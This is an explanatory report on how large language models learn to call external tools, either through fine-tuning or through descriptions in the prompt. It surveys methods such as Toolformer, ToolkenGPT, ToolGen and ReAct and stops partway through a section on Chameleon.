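# Tool-Oriented and Tool-Augmented Learning in Large Language Models

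## What do tool-oriented and tool-augmented learning mean?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Everything a chatbot does relies on this operation, which produces only text. A model on its own therefore cannot look up tomorrow's weather forecast or reserve a hotel room.

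Here, a tool is an external program, such as a search engine, a calculator or a booking service, that a model can ask to have run. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. *Tool Learning with Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that some papers count each API as a tool while others count a bundle of APIs as one. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other software.) So a paper that reports thousands of tools and one that reports dozens may be counting different things.

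A model needs information about its tools to produce the right request, and developers can provide it in two ways. In tool-oriented learning, they train the model to use tools. In tool-augmented learning, they leave the model unchanged and explain the tools in the text it receives. The rest of this report uses these meanings, but both terms also have an older meaning, and the same system can be tool-oriented in one usage and tool-augmented in the other.

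### Weights and prompts

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set by training and determine which probabilities the model computes. In pretraining, an automatic procedure runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, either on a smaller set of chosen examples or by reward, where developers score the model's attempts and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The weights do not change after training ends, even during conversations with the model.

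The prompt is the text that the model receives when someone uses it. It contains the user's question and usually a lot of text that the user never sees, such as instructions from the application's developer. All of it has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once.

In-context learning adapts a model through the prompt alone. If a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, the model will tend to continue with the French for it. This is learning only in a loose sense, because the model's weights don't change and the effect disappears when the examples are removed. But the ability to use examples in a prompt comes from training, and some models are much better at it than others. Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, warn that smaller or less capable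 models cannot make good use of prompts about tools. Tool-augmented learning therefore always depends on earlier training.

A prompt can introduce a tool through a description or a demonstration, and Qin and colleagues illustrate both with a weather service. A tool description states the tool's name, purpose and arguments (the values it needs to run). Their description introduces a function called `forecast_weather`, which takes a city and a number N and returns the city's temperature, wind and precipitation N days from today. A demonstration is a worked example of the tool in use. Their demonstration prompt pairs a question about the temperature in Shanghai tomorrow with code that calls the function for Shanghai with N set to 1, and a question about rain in London over the next two days with code that calls the function once for each day. The prompt does not explain N, so the model has to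 infer what the arguments mean from the examples.

### One weather query, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's temperature in Shanghai, in an application that gives the model a description of the forecast function. The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results to its context. It combines the tool description and the user's question into a prompt and runs the model on it.

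If all goes well, the model first generates a tool call rather than an answer. A tool call is text that names a tool and gives its arguments in a form that software can execute, in this case `forecast_weather("Shanghai", 1)`. The user's question doesn't include the number 1, so the model has to infer it from "tomorrow" and the statement that N counts days from today.

So far the model has only produced a string of characters, and nothing has happened outside it. The harness scans the output for strings in this format, stops the generation when it finds one, and runs the program. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a model fine-tuned to call five tools. The model generates text until it produces a marker meaning that a tool's result should come next. The software then interrupts the generation, calls the tool, inserts the response into the text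 and lets the model continue from there.

Say the forecast service returns 18 degrees, a light wind and no rain. The harness adds this to the context and runs the model again on the longer text, and the model continues with a sentence telling the user to expect about 18 degrees.

Each stage can fail in its own way. The model may skip the call and make up a temperature. It may call a function that does not exist, or set N to 0. The service may be down, or the model may misreport the result in its final sentence. A harness can easily reject a call that breaks the format, but a well-formed call for the wrong city looks just like a correct one.

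Many questions need more than one tool call. To find the average temperature in Beijing next week, another example from Qin and colleagues, a model needs seven daily forecasts, which it then averages. It can request them one at a time, reading each result before making the next call, or write a short program that loops over the days. A model that takes a series of actions towards a goal within a harness is called an agent.

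### Choosing a tool, then choosing what to do with it

Qin and colleagues put the loop into a formula. At step $t$ the model, which they call the controller, generates an action $a_t$ with probability

$$p_{\theta}(a_t \mid x_t, \mathcal{H}_t, q)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $x_t$ is a summary of the latest feedback from the tools and the user, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the history of earlier feedback and actions, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Take away the dependence on feedback, they observe, and what remains is ordinary language modelling. They then split the probability in two. With $c_t$ as shorthand for everything the model has to go on at step $t$ (the feedback, the history and the request together), the split is

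$$p_{\theta}(a_t \mid c_t) = \sum_{i} p_{\theta}(T_i \mid c_t) \, p_{\theta}(a_t \mid T_i, c_t)$$

The sum runs over the available tools $T_1, T_2, \dots$. The first factor is the probability of choosing tool $T_i$, and the second is the probability of the action given that choice. For example, the harness might offer a web search alongside the forecast function. If the model chooses the forecast function with probability 0.9 and then fills in the right city and day with probability 0.8, the correct call has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The search tool adds nothing to the sum because choosing it can't produce a call to the forecast function.

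A model generates the tool's name and then its arguments, token by token, rather than working out the two factors separately. The split is still useful because a model can be good at one part and poor at the other. *Planning, Creation, Usage* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests them separately with UltraTool, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with 2,032 tools. For selection, a model has to pick the right tool for each step of a plan from a set of eight. For usage, it receives the names of the right tools and has to supply only the arguments. On the Chinese version, Mistral-7B scored 74.70 for selection against 19.73 for Qwen-14B, a model about twice its size, but Qwen-14B did slightly better on usage, with 61.10 against 59.68. The tests use different scoring rules, so this change in ranking is more informative than the gap between one model's two scores.

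The formula has no separate symbol for the text that explains the tools. Adding one makes the two kinds of learning easy to tell apart. If $D$ stands for the descriptions and demonstrations in the prompt, the probability of an action becomes

$$p_{\theta}(a_t \mid x_t, \mathcal{H}_t, q, D)$$

Tool-oriented learning changes $\theta$. Tool-augmented learning changes $D$ and leaves $\theta$ alone.

### The same two names, sorted by purpose or by method

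Qin and colleagues used the names differently in the first version of their paper, from April 2023, where they sorted research by what the tools were for. In tool-augmented learning, which they called "tool for AI", the results of tools improve what the model writes. In tool-oriented learning, or "AI for tool", the model operates the tools and makes a sequence of decisions in place of a person. By this reading, the Shanghai query is tool-augmented because the user wants a better answer, while a request to book a flight to Beijing is tool-oriented because the user wants the seat, and anything the model writes afterwards is secondary.

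A method's purpose does not indicate how its model was trained. The tool-augmented group of Qin and colleagues includes both Toolformer, which its developers fine-tuned, and methods that only prompt a model to write Python. It also includes kNN-LM, which blends the model's next-word probabilities with those of a second model that looks up similar passages, and makes no tool calls. The boundary between the groups is also hard to apply consistently. Qin and colleagues put dialogue systems that consult a search engine in the tool-augmented group, but they put WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, in the tool-oriented group. A later version of the paper drops the split.

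Huang and colleagues gave the terms the meanings used in this reference. In the related-work section of the UltraTool paper, tool-oriented learning "involves directly fine-tuning the LLMs to master tool usage", while tool-augmented learning relies on descriptions and demonstrations in the prompt. They cite Qin and colleagues one sentence earlier but do not mention that they have changed the terms' meanings. The change affects how Toolformer is classified. It is tool-augmented by purpose, because its tools help it complete a text, but tool-oriented by method, because its developers changed its weights.

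*Empowering Large Language Models*, a tutorial proposal by Wang, Qin and colleagues, still follows the older usage. It divides the field into "tools for LLMs" and "LLMs for tools" under the same two names, although it cites the UltraTool paper. Qu and colleagues use "tool-augmented LLMs" even more loosely, for any language model with access to tools, however it acquired the ability. Readers therefore have to check which sense a paper is using.

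Two of Huang and colleagues' examples also look misplaced by their own definition. They cite HuggingGPT as a case of fine-tuning, but it is purely tool-augmented learning. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) describe a system in which ChatGPT plans a task and hands the parts to specialised models hosted on the website Hugging Face. ChatGPT gets its instructions, worked examples and descriptions of the available models through the prompt. Shen, Song and colleagues describe no fine-tuning step, and they count it as an advantage that a new model can join the system as soon as somebody supplies a description.

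The other doubtful case is Gorilla, which Huang and colleagues cite as in-context. To build it, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B to write calls to machine-learning APIs. They trained it both with and without the relevant documentation in the prompt, and it can run either way. The in-context label is at best half right, because the method also changes the model's weights.

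HuggingGPT may be labeled tool-oriented because Qin and colleagues had listed it that way under their own definition, and the label was kept when the definition changed. This is a guess, and it can't explain the placement of Gorilla, which appeared after the first version of their paper. The UltraTool results don't depend on how either system is classified.

Later surveys mostly use plainer terms. Qu and colleagues distinguish tuning-based from tuning-free methods, and they classify each of the three systems as one would expect from its own paper.

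| System | Sorted by purpose (Qin and colleagues) | Sorted by method (Huang and colleagues) | Label in Qu and colleagues | What its developers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | tool-augmented | tool-oriented | tuning-based | fine-tuned GPT-J |
| HuggingGPT | tool-oriented | tool-oriented (doubtful) | tuning-free | prompted ChatGPT |
| Gorilla | appeared later | tool-augmented (doubtful) | tuning-based | fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, with and without documentation in the prompt |

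Qu and colleagues also apply their labels stage by stage. They divide tool use into four stages: planning the task, selecting a tool, calling it and writing the response. They then classify each method by which stage it improves and whether it does so by tuning. This scheme can describe a system whose developers trained it for one stage and prompted it for the next.

The newest of these surveys, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), divides methods into three groups: prompting a frozen model, supervised learning from examples, and learning from rewards. The last two change the model's weights, so they fall under tool-oriented learning as defined here. Hu and colleagues expect production systems to combine all three. HuggingGPT is a problem in this survey too. The introduction cites it as the example of supervised learning, but the history of the field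 correctly describes it as a prompting method.

### The skill of calling and the knowledge of a tool

Gorilla is hard to classify mainly because "weights or prompt?" combines two questions. One is where the model gets its general skill at calling tools, which includes producing a call when one would help, keeping to the format, using the result, and going on to the next step. The other is where it gets its knowledge of the particular tool, for instance that a function named `forecast_weather` exists and that N counts days from today. The skill and the knowledge can each be stored in the weights or supplied in the prompt, which gives four combinations.

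| | Knowledge of the particular tool in the weights | Knowledge of the particular tool in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **General calling skill in the weights** | Toolformer: fine-tuned on calls to five fixed tools, tested with no examples in the prompt | Gorilla with documentation: fine-tuned to write API calls, with the documentation of an API added to each request |
| **General calling skill in the prompt** | Program-Aided Language Models: the prompt asks for reasoning in the form of Python code, and the model's command of Python comes from pretraining | HuggingGPT: the prompt supplies the procedure, the format, worked examples and descriptions of the models to call |

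The combination of prompted skill and remembered tool is easy to overlook because nobody sets out to train it. It arises when a tool is common enough that its documentation, or code that uses it, appears in the pretraining data. Python is a favourable case, and Torch Hub, a public collection of machine-learning models, is a less favourable one. When Patil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for Torch Hub calls without showing it any documentation, more than a third of its replies contained a call that matched nothing in their database of real ones. This is a form of tool hallucination, a term that covers calling a tool that does not exist or does not fit the task, inventing arguments, and reporting a call that was never made.

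The table simplifies these distinctions. ChatGPT had already been trained extensively, including to follow instructions, before HuggingGPT was built on it, so "skill in the prompt" can only mean that the prompt spells out the procedure and that the builders did no tool-use training of their own. A model may also have information about a tool in both its weights and its prompt, such as an old version of the documentation from pretraining and the current version in the prompt. The table doesn't show which version the model will follow if they conflict.

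Still, a system's position in the table determines what developers have to do when a tool changes. Suppose a weather service starts numbering today as day 1 instead of day 0. If the knowledge of the tool is in the prompt, a developer edits one line of the description. If it is in the weights, the model keeps requesting the wrong day until someone retrains it or adds a correction to the prompt that the model follows.

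## How does fine-tuning teach a model particular tools?

In 2022 and 2023, several research groups trained models on a short, fixed list of tools. The models needed no tool descriptions at run time because training had put each tool's name, call format and typical uses into the weights. Developers have since mostly switched to putting descriptions in the prompt. The early systems are no longer used as products, but researchers are still extending one of the techniques, which gives each tool its own token.

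The main obstacle to fine-tuning a model on tool calls was a shortage of training data. Ordinary text contains many facts that somebody looked up or calculated, but it almost never shows the lookup or calculation. For example, an article about the Nile gives the river's length but leaves out the search that found it. Researchers therefore had to write the tool calls themselves or find a way to generate them.

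### TALM: growing a training set from 150 examples

In *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) wrote a few examples and had the model generate the rest. They used T5, a family of Google language models, in three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

Each training example is one line of text containing the task, the input to the tool, the tool's result and the final answer. In one example, the task is to say how hot New York will get today, the tool input is a weather lookup for the region NYC, the result includes a high of 20 degrees, and the answer is a sentence giving that figure. Fine-tuning on such lines teaches the model to write tool calls and use the results.

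To get more of these lines, Parisi and colleagues used a loop that they call self-play. It starts with a small set of complete examples and a much larger set of tasks that have known answers but no tool calls. Each round has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the complete examples.
2. For each task, sample up to 600 tool inputs from the model, run them, and let the model write an answer from each result.
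3. Wherever the answer matches the known one, add the whole sequence to the complete examples.

The next round begins with the larger set. Parisi and colleagues point out that this is a simple case of reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. Checking only the answer is easy, but it doesn't show whether the tool helped. If a model runs a pointless search and then answers correctly from memory, the search still goes into the training data.

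On two datasets, the method improved the models after one round, and they kept improving over three. For Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries, the tool was a search engine and the loop started from 150 examples. The smallest model with the search tool beat the largest model without it. For MathQA, a set of word problems, the tool evaluated formulas and the loop started from about 2,000 examples.

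That comparison favors the tool. The search index held only the Wikipedia passages that the dataset's creators had marked as containing answers, which made searching far easier than it would be across all of Wikipedia, and the models without the tool had nothing to consult. Parisi and colleagues also tried a public search engine, but they show only one example. When asked what Wordle is, the model with search described the word game, while the model without it answered "a word generator".

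### Toolformer: keeping the calls that make text easier to predict

Unlike TALM, which can only learn from tasks with known answers, Toolformer can learn from any text. Schick and colleagues started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a sample of ordinary web pages. Their five tools were a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator, a calendar and a translator into English.

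For each tool, Toolformer used a prompt containing a few sentences with calls inserted in sensible places, and GPT-J annotated the web pages in the same style. One example inserts the question "Where was Joe Biden born?" just before "Scranton" in a sentence about his birthplace. By default, Toolformer kept up to five positions per text where GPT-J gave a probability above 5% to starting a call, sampled up to five calls at each position, and then ran all the calls.

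Many of these calls were useless, so the method depends on a filter. Its premise is that a good call returns something that makes the next few words easier to predict. Schick and colleagues measure this with a loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually follow:

$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p_M(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1})$$

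Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the text, $i$ is the position of the call, $p_M$ is the probability that the model assigns, and $\mathbf{z}$ is extra text placed in front. The weights $w$ add up to 1 and shrink from 1/3 for the first token after the call to 1/15 for the fifth. They are zero after that, so a result has to help the model predict the first few tokens after the call.

The filter compares two values of this loss. With $c_i$ for the call, $r_i$ for its result, $e(\cdot)$ for the call written out as text and $\varepsilon$ for an empty string, they are

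$$L_i^+ = L_i(e(c_i, r_i))$$

$$L_i^- = \min\left(L_i(\varepsilon),\; L_i(e(c_i, \varepsilon))\right)$$

and a call stays in the dataset only if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

$L_i^+$ is the loss when the model is given the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The second is included because the wording of a call can give away the answer. A question that begins "In which state" makes the name of a state more likely even without a result, and the filter should count only the improvement that comes from the result.

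This table uses the sentence "The room is 16 feet square, so its area is 256 square feet", with a possible calculator call just before "256". The losses are invented for illustration.

| Text placed in front | Loss for 16 × 16 | Loss for 16 + 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| The call without its result | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| The call with its result | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Difference, $L_i^- - L_i^+$ | 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5 | 2.2 − 2.3 = −0.1 |

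Schick and colleagues set the threshold $\tau_f$ at 0.5 for the calculator and the translator and at 1.0 for the other tools, so the multiplication passes and the addition fails. Because the loss is a weighted average of logarithms, a drop of 1.5 means the model's typical probability for the next few tokens rose by a factor of about 4.5, and a drop of 1.0 means it rose by a factor of about 2.7.

The scores of real calls mostly look sensible. A question about the length of the Nile, placed before the text states it, scored 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 by 23, prompted by the phrase "85 patients (23%)", scored −0.02. But the score measures how much a call helps predict the text, which is only a proxy for usefulness. A search for "Fast train success" returned an irrelevant passage about a hit single and still scored 0.92, just below the threshold for searches. A calendar call before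 the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored 0.33 and missed its threshold, though Schick and colleagues judged it useful.

Toolformer inserted the surviving calls into the original web pages and fine-tuned GPT-J on the result. The training data had 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches but only 3,680 with calculator calls, even though the procedure had searched more than a million documents for calculator examples.

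The table compares Toolformer with the original GPT-J, Toolformer with its tool calls disabled, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. None of the prompts included worked examples.

| Benchmark | Main tool | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (facts) | question answering | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | calculator | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
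| SVAMP (arithmetic) | calculator | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | calculator | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Wikipedia search | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Dateset (dates) | calendar | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Toolformer did best on tasks that a single tool call can mostly solve, such as arithmetic. On trivia questions, it scored well below GPT-3, which Schick and colleagues attribute to a crude search engine and to Toolformer's inability to rephrase a failed search. On questions in six languages other than English, Toolformer scored slightly higher in every language when it could call tools. In three languages it still scored below plain GPT-J, mainly because the extra training on web pages had made the model worse in those languages.

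Fine-tuning taught Toolformer to write tool calls, but much of its tool use depended on a setting that the researchers chose. In the main experiments, the software started a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if the model ranked an ordinary word first. When the researchers always took the most likely token instead, Toolformer called a tool on only 8.5% of the items in WebQuestions, another trivia benchmark. It scored 19.3, compared with 18.9 with calls switched off and 26.3 under the top-ten rule. These results partly undercut Schick and colleagues' claim that the model learns for itself when to call a tool.

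Toolformer also could not chain calls by feeding one tool's output into another. Schick and colleagues had generated the calls for each tool separately, so no training example showed a chain, and they allowed only one call per question in testing. This mattered on TempLAMA, a benchmark of facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. The natural approach there is to get the date from the calendar and then include it in a question to another tool, but Toolformer used the calendar on only 0.2% of the items.

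### ToolkenGPT: a new token for each tool

Toolformer's training adjusts all of the model's weights to add five tools. *ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small set of new numbers for each tool.

Their method changes the last step of a language model's computation. By that point the model has condensed the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state $h_{i-1}$. It also has a matrix $W_\nu$ with one row of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Hao and colleagues attach a second matrix, $W_\tau$, with one row per tool:

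$$P(t_i \mid t_{<i}) = \mathrm{softmax}([W_\nu; W_\tau] \cdot h_{i-1})$$

The model can now choose either a word or a tool as the next token $t_i$. If it chooses the token for the squaring tool, the software pauses generation and gives the model a different prompt, with several demonstrations of that tool alone. The model fills in the argument, the software runs the tool and inserts the result, and the model continues the text. The new embedding therefore determines when to use the tool, while the model still learns how to fill in the arguments from demonstrations in the prompt.

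To train the embeddings, Hao and colleagues take text such as "the area is 256 square feet" and put the squaring token where the number begins. Training then adjusts only $W_\tau$ to make that token more probable at that point. This took two minutes on one consumer graphics card, while LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the model, took 40 minutes on eight data-centre processors. On questions that need one operation, LoRA scored 0.62 and the embeddings scored 0.55.

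Hao and colleagues compared their method, ToolkenGPT, with ReAct, a prompting technique in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. With four arithmetic tools, ToolkenGPT scored 0.33 and ReAct 0.32. With thirteen tools, ToolkenGPT scored 0.73 against 0.57 on one-step questions and 0.15 against 0.06 on questions with several steps. The multi-step test had only 60 questions, so 0.15 is nine correct answers. Still, the embeddings were trained only on one-step examples, which suggests that they can also work in multi-step problems.

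The ReAct prompt listed all thirteen tools but had room for only five tool demonstrations. When Hao and colleagues also gave ReAct the separate argument prompt, its one-step score rose only from 0.57 to 0.60. So most of ToolkenGPT's advantage came from choosing the right tool at the right time.

A tool's embedding can capture information that its name leaves out, as a test in a simulated household shows. The 58 tools were actions and objects, and the model had to produce a plan that the simulator could carry out. ToolkenGPT succeeded on 68% of the tasks, compared with 20% for a prompt containing the list of actions and three sample plans. In one task, the instructions mentioned sitting at a desk. All the prompted methods produced a plan to sit *on* the desk, because the simulator's "sit" action means "sit on". ToolkenGPT had learned from its training examples to choose the chair.

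The largest set had 234 tools, each of which looked up one kind of fact in the database Wikidata, such as the winner of a competition. ToolkenGPT did much better than prompting, which Hao and colleagues took as evidence of a fundamental limit on learning from prompts. But part of the gap reflects the hardware and models of 2023. Their model's context window held 2,048 tokens, enough for full descriptions and demonstrations of only 30 tools, so in the larger tests the prompt left out most of the tools. ToolkenGPT also did better in the 30-tool test, which is a fairer comparison because the prompt covered every tool.

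### Giving tool tokens a head start

A new embedding starts as meaningless numbers, even though the model has already learned much about words such as "add" and "multiply". In *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead start each tool's embedding at the average of the embeddings of the words in its name. They also add a penalty, $\lambda \lVert W_\tau - W_\tau^0 \rVert^2$, to the training loss. The penalty grows as the embeddings $W_\tau$ move away from their starting values $W_\tau^0$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

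They tested this on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using the four-tool arithmetic benchmark from the ToolkenGPT paper.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (prompting) | 0.146 | 0.252 | 0.512 |
| ToolkenGPT | 0.140 | 0.217 | 0.479 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.155 | 0.285 | 0.542 |

The new method is the best at every model size, but plain ToolkenGPT now does worse than prompting at every size. On multi-step questions with thirteen tools, prompting the largest model beat both kinds of tool token, scoring 0.176 against 0.162 for the new method and 0.147 for ToolkenGPT. Tool tokens still clearly beat prompting on one-step questions.

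The embeddings' starting values seem to matter less than the paper's title implies. The largest model scored 0.453 when Li and colleagues started the embeddings from irrelevant words, and 0.468 when they used the tools' names. Strengthening the penalty made a bigger difference, raising the score from 0.498 to 0.542. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for planning sequences of tool calls, also starts its tool tokens from text about each tool.

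### From 234 tools to 47,000

ToolGen extends this idea to the roughly 47,000 tools in ToolBench, a large collection of real APIs. It gives each tool its own token and fine-tunes the model itself as well as the new embeddings. *LoSemB* (2025) lists four stages in ToolGen's process: creating the tokens, memorising which documentation belongs to which token, learning to produce the right token for a user's request, and practising complete tasks. When the model picks a tool, the software blocks any output that isn't a real tool's token, so the model cannot invent a tool.

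At this scale the vocabulary becomes a problem. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Llama-3-8B, which has 128,256 tokens, would need almost 47,000 more. It also argues that separate tokens hide how tools relate. For example, the question of whether it is a good day to take a child to the park requires tools for both weather and air quality, but any particular pair of tools rarely appears together in the training data.

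Their alternative represents each tool as a short sequence of shared codes. The weather and air-quality tools might share a first code for something like outdoor conditions but have different second codes. With $L$ positions and $K$ possible codes for each, $L \times K$ new tokens can represent up to $K^L$ tools. For example, two positions with 250 codes each would cover 62,500 tools with 500 tokens. The codes depend on the tools' descriptions and on which tools people use together. Fang and colleagues report better results than ToolGen's on the same benchmark.

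That benchmark may be the weak point of this line of work. Its requests are long and spell out everything the user wants, unlike most of what people type. In *ToolSense*, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) trained several ToolGen-style models and wrote 500 shorter, vaguer requests with the help of a language model. They counted a request as a success if any suitable tool appeared among the model's top 50 suggestions. The models succeeded on 90 to 96% of requests in one of the standard sets, but on only 27 to 44% of the new ones. A standard text-embedding model, which looks for tool descriptions similar in meaning to the request, succeeded on 56% of the new requests.

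Hathidara and colleagues also tested the models on what the tools do. Some scored close to chance, even though they retrieved tools well on the standard requests. Nearly all the models scored higher after memorising the documentation than after the next stage, which trained them to match requests to tokens. So a model can learn which token usually follows a certain style of request while losing information about the tool that token represents. These models were fairly small, mostly with 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may retain more.

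### New tools and changed tools

Each of these methods needs training data for every tool it adds. Hao and colleagues varied the amount for ToolkenGPT. With 30 Wikidata tools, accuracy was 0.56 with 10 real examples per tool, 0.90 with 20 and 0.95 with 40. New tools lack real examples, however, and when ChatGPT wrote the examples from each tool's description instead, 40 per tool gave an accuracy of only 0.52. *Chain-of-Tools* (2025) tries to avoid needing examples of every tool by matching tools to the hidden states of a frozen model, and its tests include 837 tools that were absent from training.

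A tool that changes after training is harder to deal with, as with the weather service that renumbered its days. The change can also affect the text the model writes after the call. If the operator of Toolformer's translator switched its output from English to French, Toolformer would have to continue an English sentence after a French result.

When tools change, how much of a model's learned information becomes outdated depends on what its weights store. With ToolkenGPT, a developer can handle a new argument format by editing the demonstrations and can remove a tool by deleting its row from $W_\tau$, but a change in the tool's purpose would still require a new embedding. Tool changes affect ToolGen-style models more because their training spreads the documentation through the weights. The forgetting that Hathidara and colleagues found suggests that further training could damage what these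 models learned about other tools.

Li and colleagues write that a model often has to be completely retrained when its tools are updated. The mechanism is hard to dispute, but they don't measure how quickly performance falls when a tool changes, so the size of the problem is unclear.

Developers got around this problem by moving the tool's details back into the prompt. OpenAI announced function calling on 13 June 2023, according to the reference list of *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026). This feature lets developers describe their own functions in each request. For catalogues too large to fit in a prompt, Hathidara and colleagues say the dominant approach is to have software search for the descriptions closest to the user's request and give the model only those. These descriptions still take up space in the context every time.

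## How does a model use a tool it only reads about in its prompt?

A model that only reads about a tool has to work out every call from the text in its prompt, helped by whatever it learned in training about similar tools.

### What one prompt leaves to the model

Here is an invented prompt for the weather function from the first section, except that the function now expects a country code after the city.

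```
You can call this tool by writing the call on a line of its own.

forecast_weather(city, n)
Returns the temperature, wind and precipitation in a city
n days from today. n is a whole number from 0 to 10.

Example: to find out whether it will rain in London tomorrow, write
forecast_weather("London, GB", 1)

Today is Tuesday 6 October 2026.
The user wants to know how warm it will be in Shanghai on Friday.
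```

A capable model continues with `forecast_weather("Shanghai, CN", 3)`, although neither "CN" nor "3" appears anywhere in the prompt.

The model works out the 3 from the description and the date, much as it worked out the 1 for "tomorrow" in the first section. The "CN" comes from the demonstration, because the description doesn't mention country codes. The model has to recognise "GB" as the code for the United Kingdom, know the code for China, and assume that every city needs one. That assumption is partly a guess when there is only one example, since the code might be there only to distinguish London in England from London in Canada. A second example with another city would show whether the code is always needed.

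The two parts don't cover every case. For example, if the user asks about Christmas, the 10-day limit rules out a call, but the prompt doesn't show the model what to write instead.

Commercial systems usually describe a tool's arguments in a schema, which lists each argument's name and type and marks the required ones. Software can check a call against the schema before running it, but a wrong value of the right type, such as "Shanghai, GB", would still pass.

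### ReAct: one step at a time

The early prompting systems differ mainly in how much the model decides before the first tool runs. In ReAct, it decides only the next step. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with a few handwritten examples of people solving tasks. The examples move between thoughts (written reasoning), actions, and observations (the text that comes back from an action). Formally, the model picks its next action from an enlarged set

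$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains the actions that software can carry out and $\mathcal{L}$ contains any piece of text. A thought comes from $\mathcal{L}$ and produces no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context from $c_t$ to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. That can still change what happens next, because the model computes every later action from the context, which now includes the plan or note it has just written. In one of their examples, a model without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

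The example comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The best of six ReAct prompts, each with two worked examples per task type, succeeded in 71% of 134 new games. The best prompt with the thoughts removed succeeded in 45%, and an agent trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type succeeded in 37%. The choice of examples mattered a lot, as the worst ReAct prompt succeeded in only 48%.

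ReAct did less well on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. It answered 27.4% correctly with a simple Wikipedia tool, while the same model reasoning from memory answered 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures. When the model worked from memory, it failed mostly because it made up facts. None of the sampled failures with the tool had that cause, but 23% followed a search that found nothing useful, and 47% were reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action in a loop. The score rose to 35.1% when the model fell back on memory whenever ReAct had no answer after seven steps.

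ReAct also needed a large model. With the 8-billion and 62-billion versions of PaLM, it was the worst of the four prompting methods tested. Fine-tuning those versions on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts made it the best of the four, so the smaller models could learn the pattern, but not from a handful of examples in the prompt.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld result. It attributes the performance to how closely the examples resemble the test tasks, not to the thoughts, and reports that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms hurt performance. Yao and colleagues did draw their examples from the same task types as the test games. But similarity can't explain why removing the thoughts lowered the success rate in their own experiment, because both prompts used the same examples. The criticism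 is stronger against the idea that a few examples teach a model to plan in general. A developer whose users make unpredictable requests can't count on having a similar example in the prompt.

### HuggingGPT and Chameleon: the plan first

HuggingGPT has ChatGPT plan the whole job before any tool runs. The model turns the request into a list of tasks, each with a type, a number, its arguments and the numbers of the tasks it depends on. Suppose the user wants a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a person in another picture. The plan has one task that detects the pose and another that generates the new picture. ChatGPT writes the plan before the pose has been detected, so it puts a placeholder in the second task, which the software later replaces with the first task's output.

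ChatGPT then chooses a model for each task from the models' descriptions. Hugging Face hosts too many models to describe in one prompt, so the software keeps those of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and puts only the top few descriptions in the prompt. The software runs the chosen models and returns their results to ChatGPT, which writes the reply.

Shen and colleagues asked human experts to judge the system on 130 requests. It resolved 63% of them using GPT-3.5 as the controller, but only 16% using Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The experts had passed 79% of Vicuna's plans, so most of its failures happened despite an acceptable plan.

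The plans in Chameleon are simpler. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, have a language model write a list of tool names, which they express as

$$p \leftarrow \mathcal{P}(x_0; \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{D})$$

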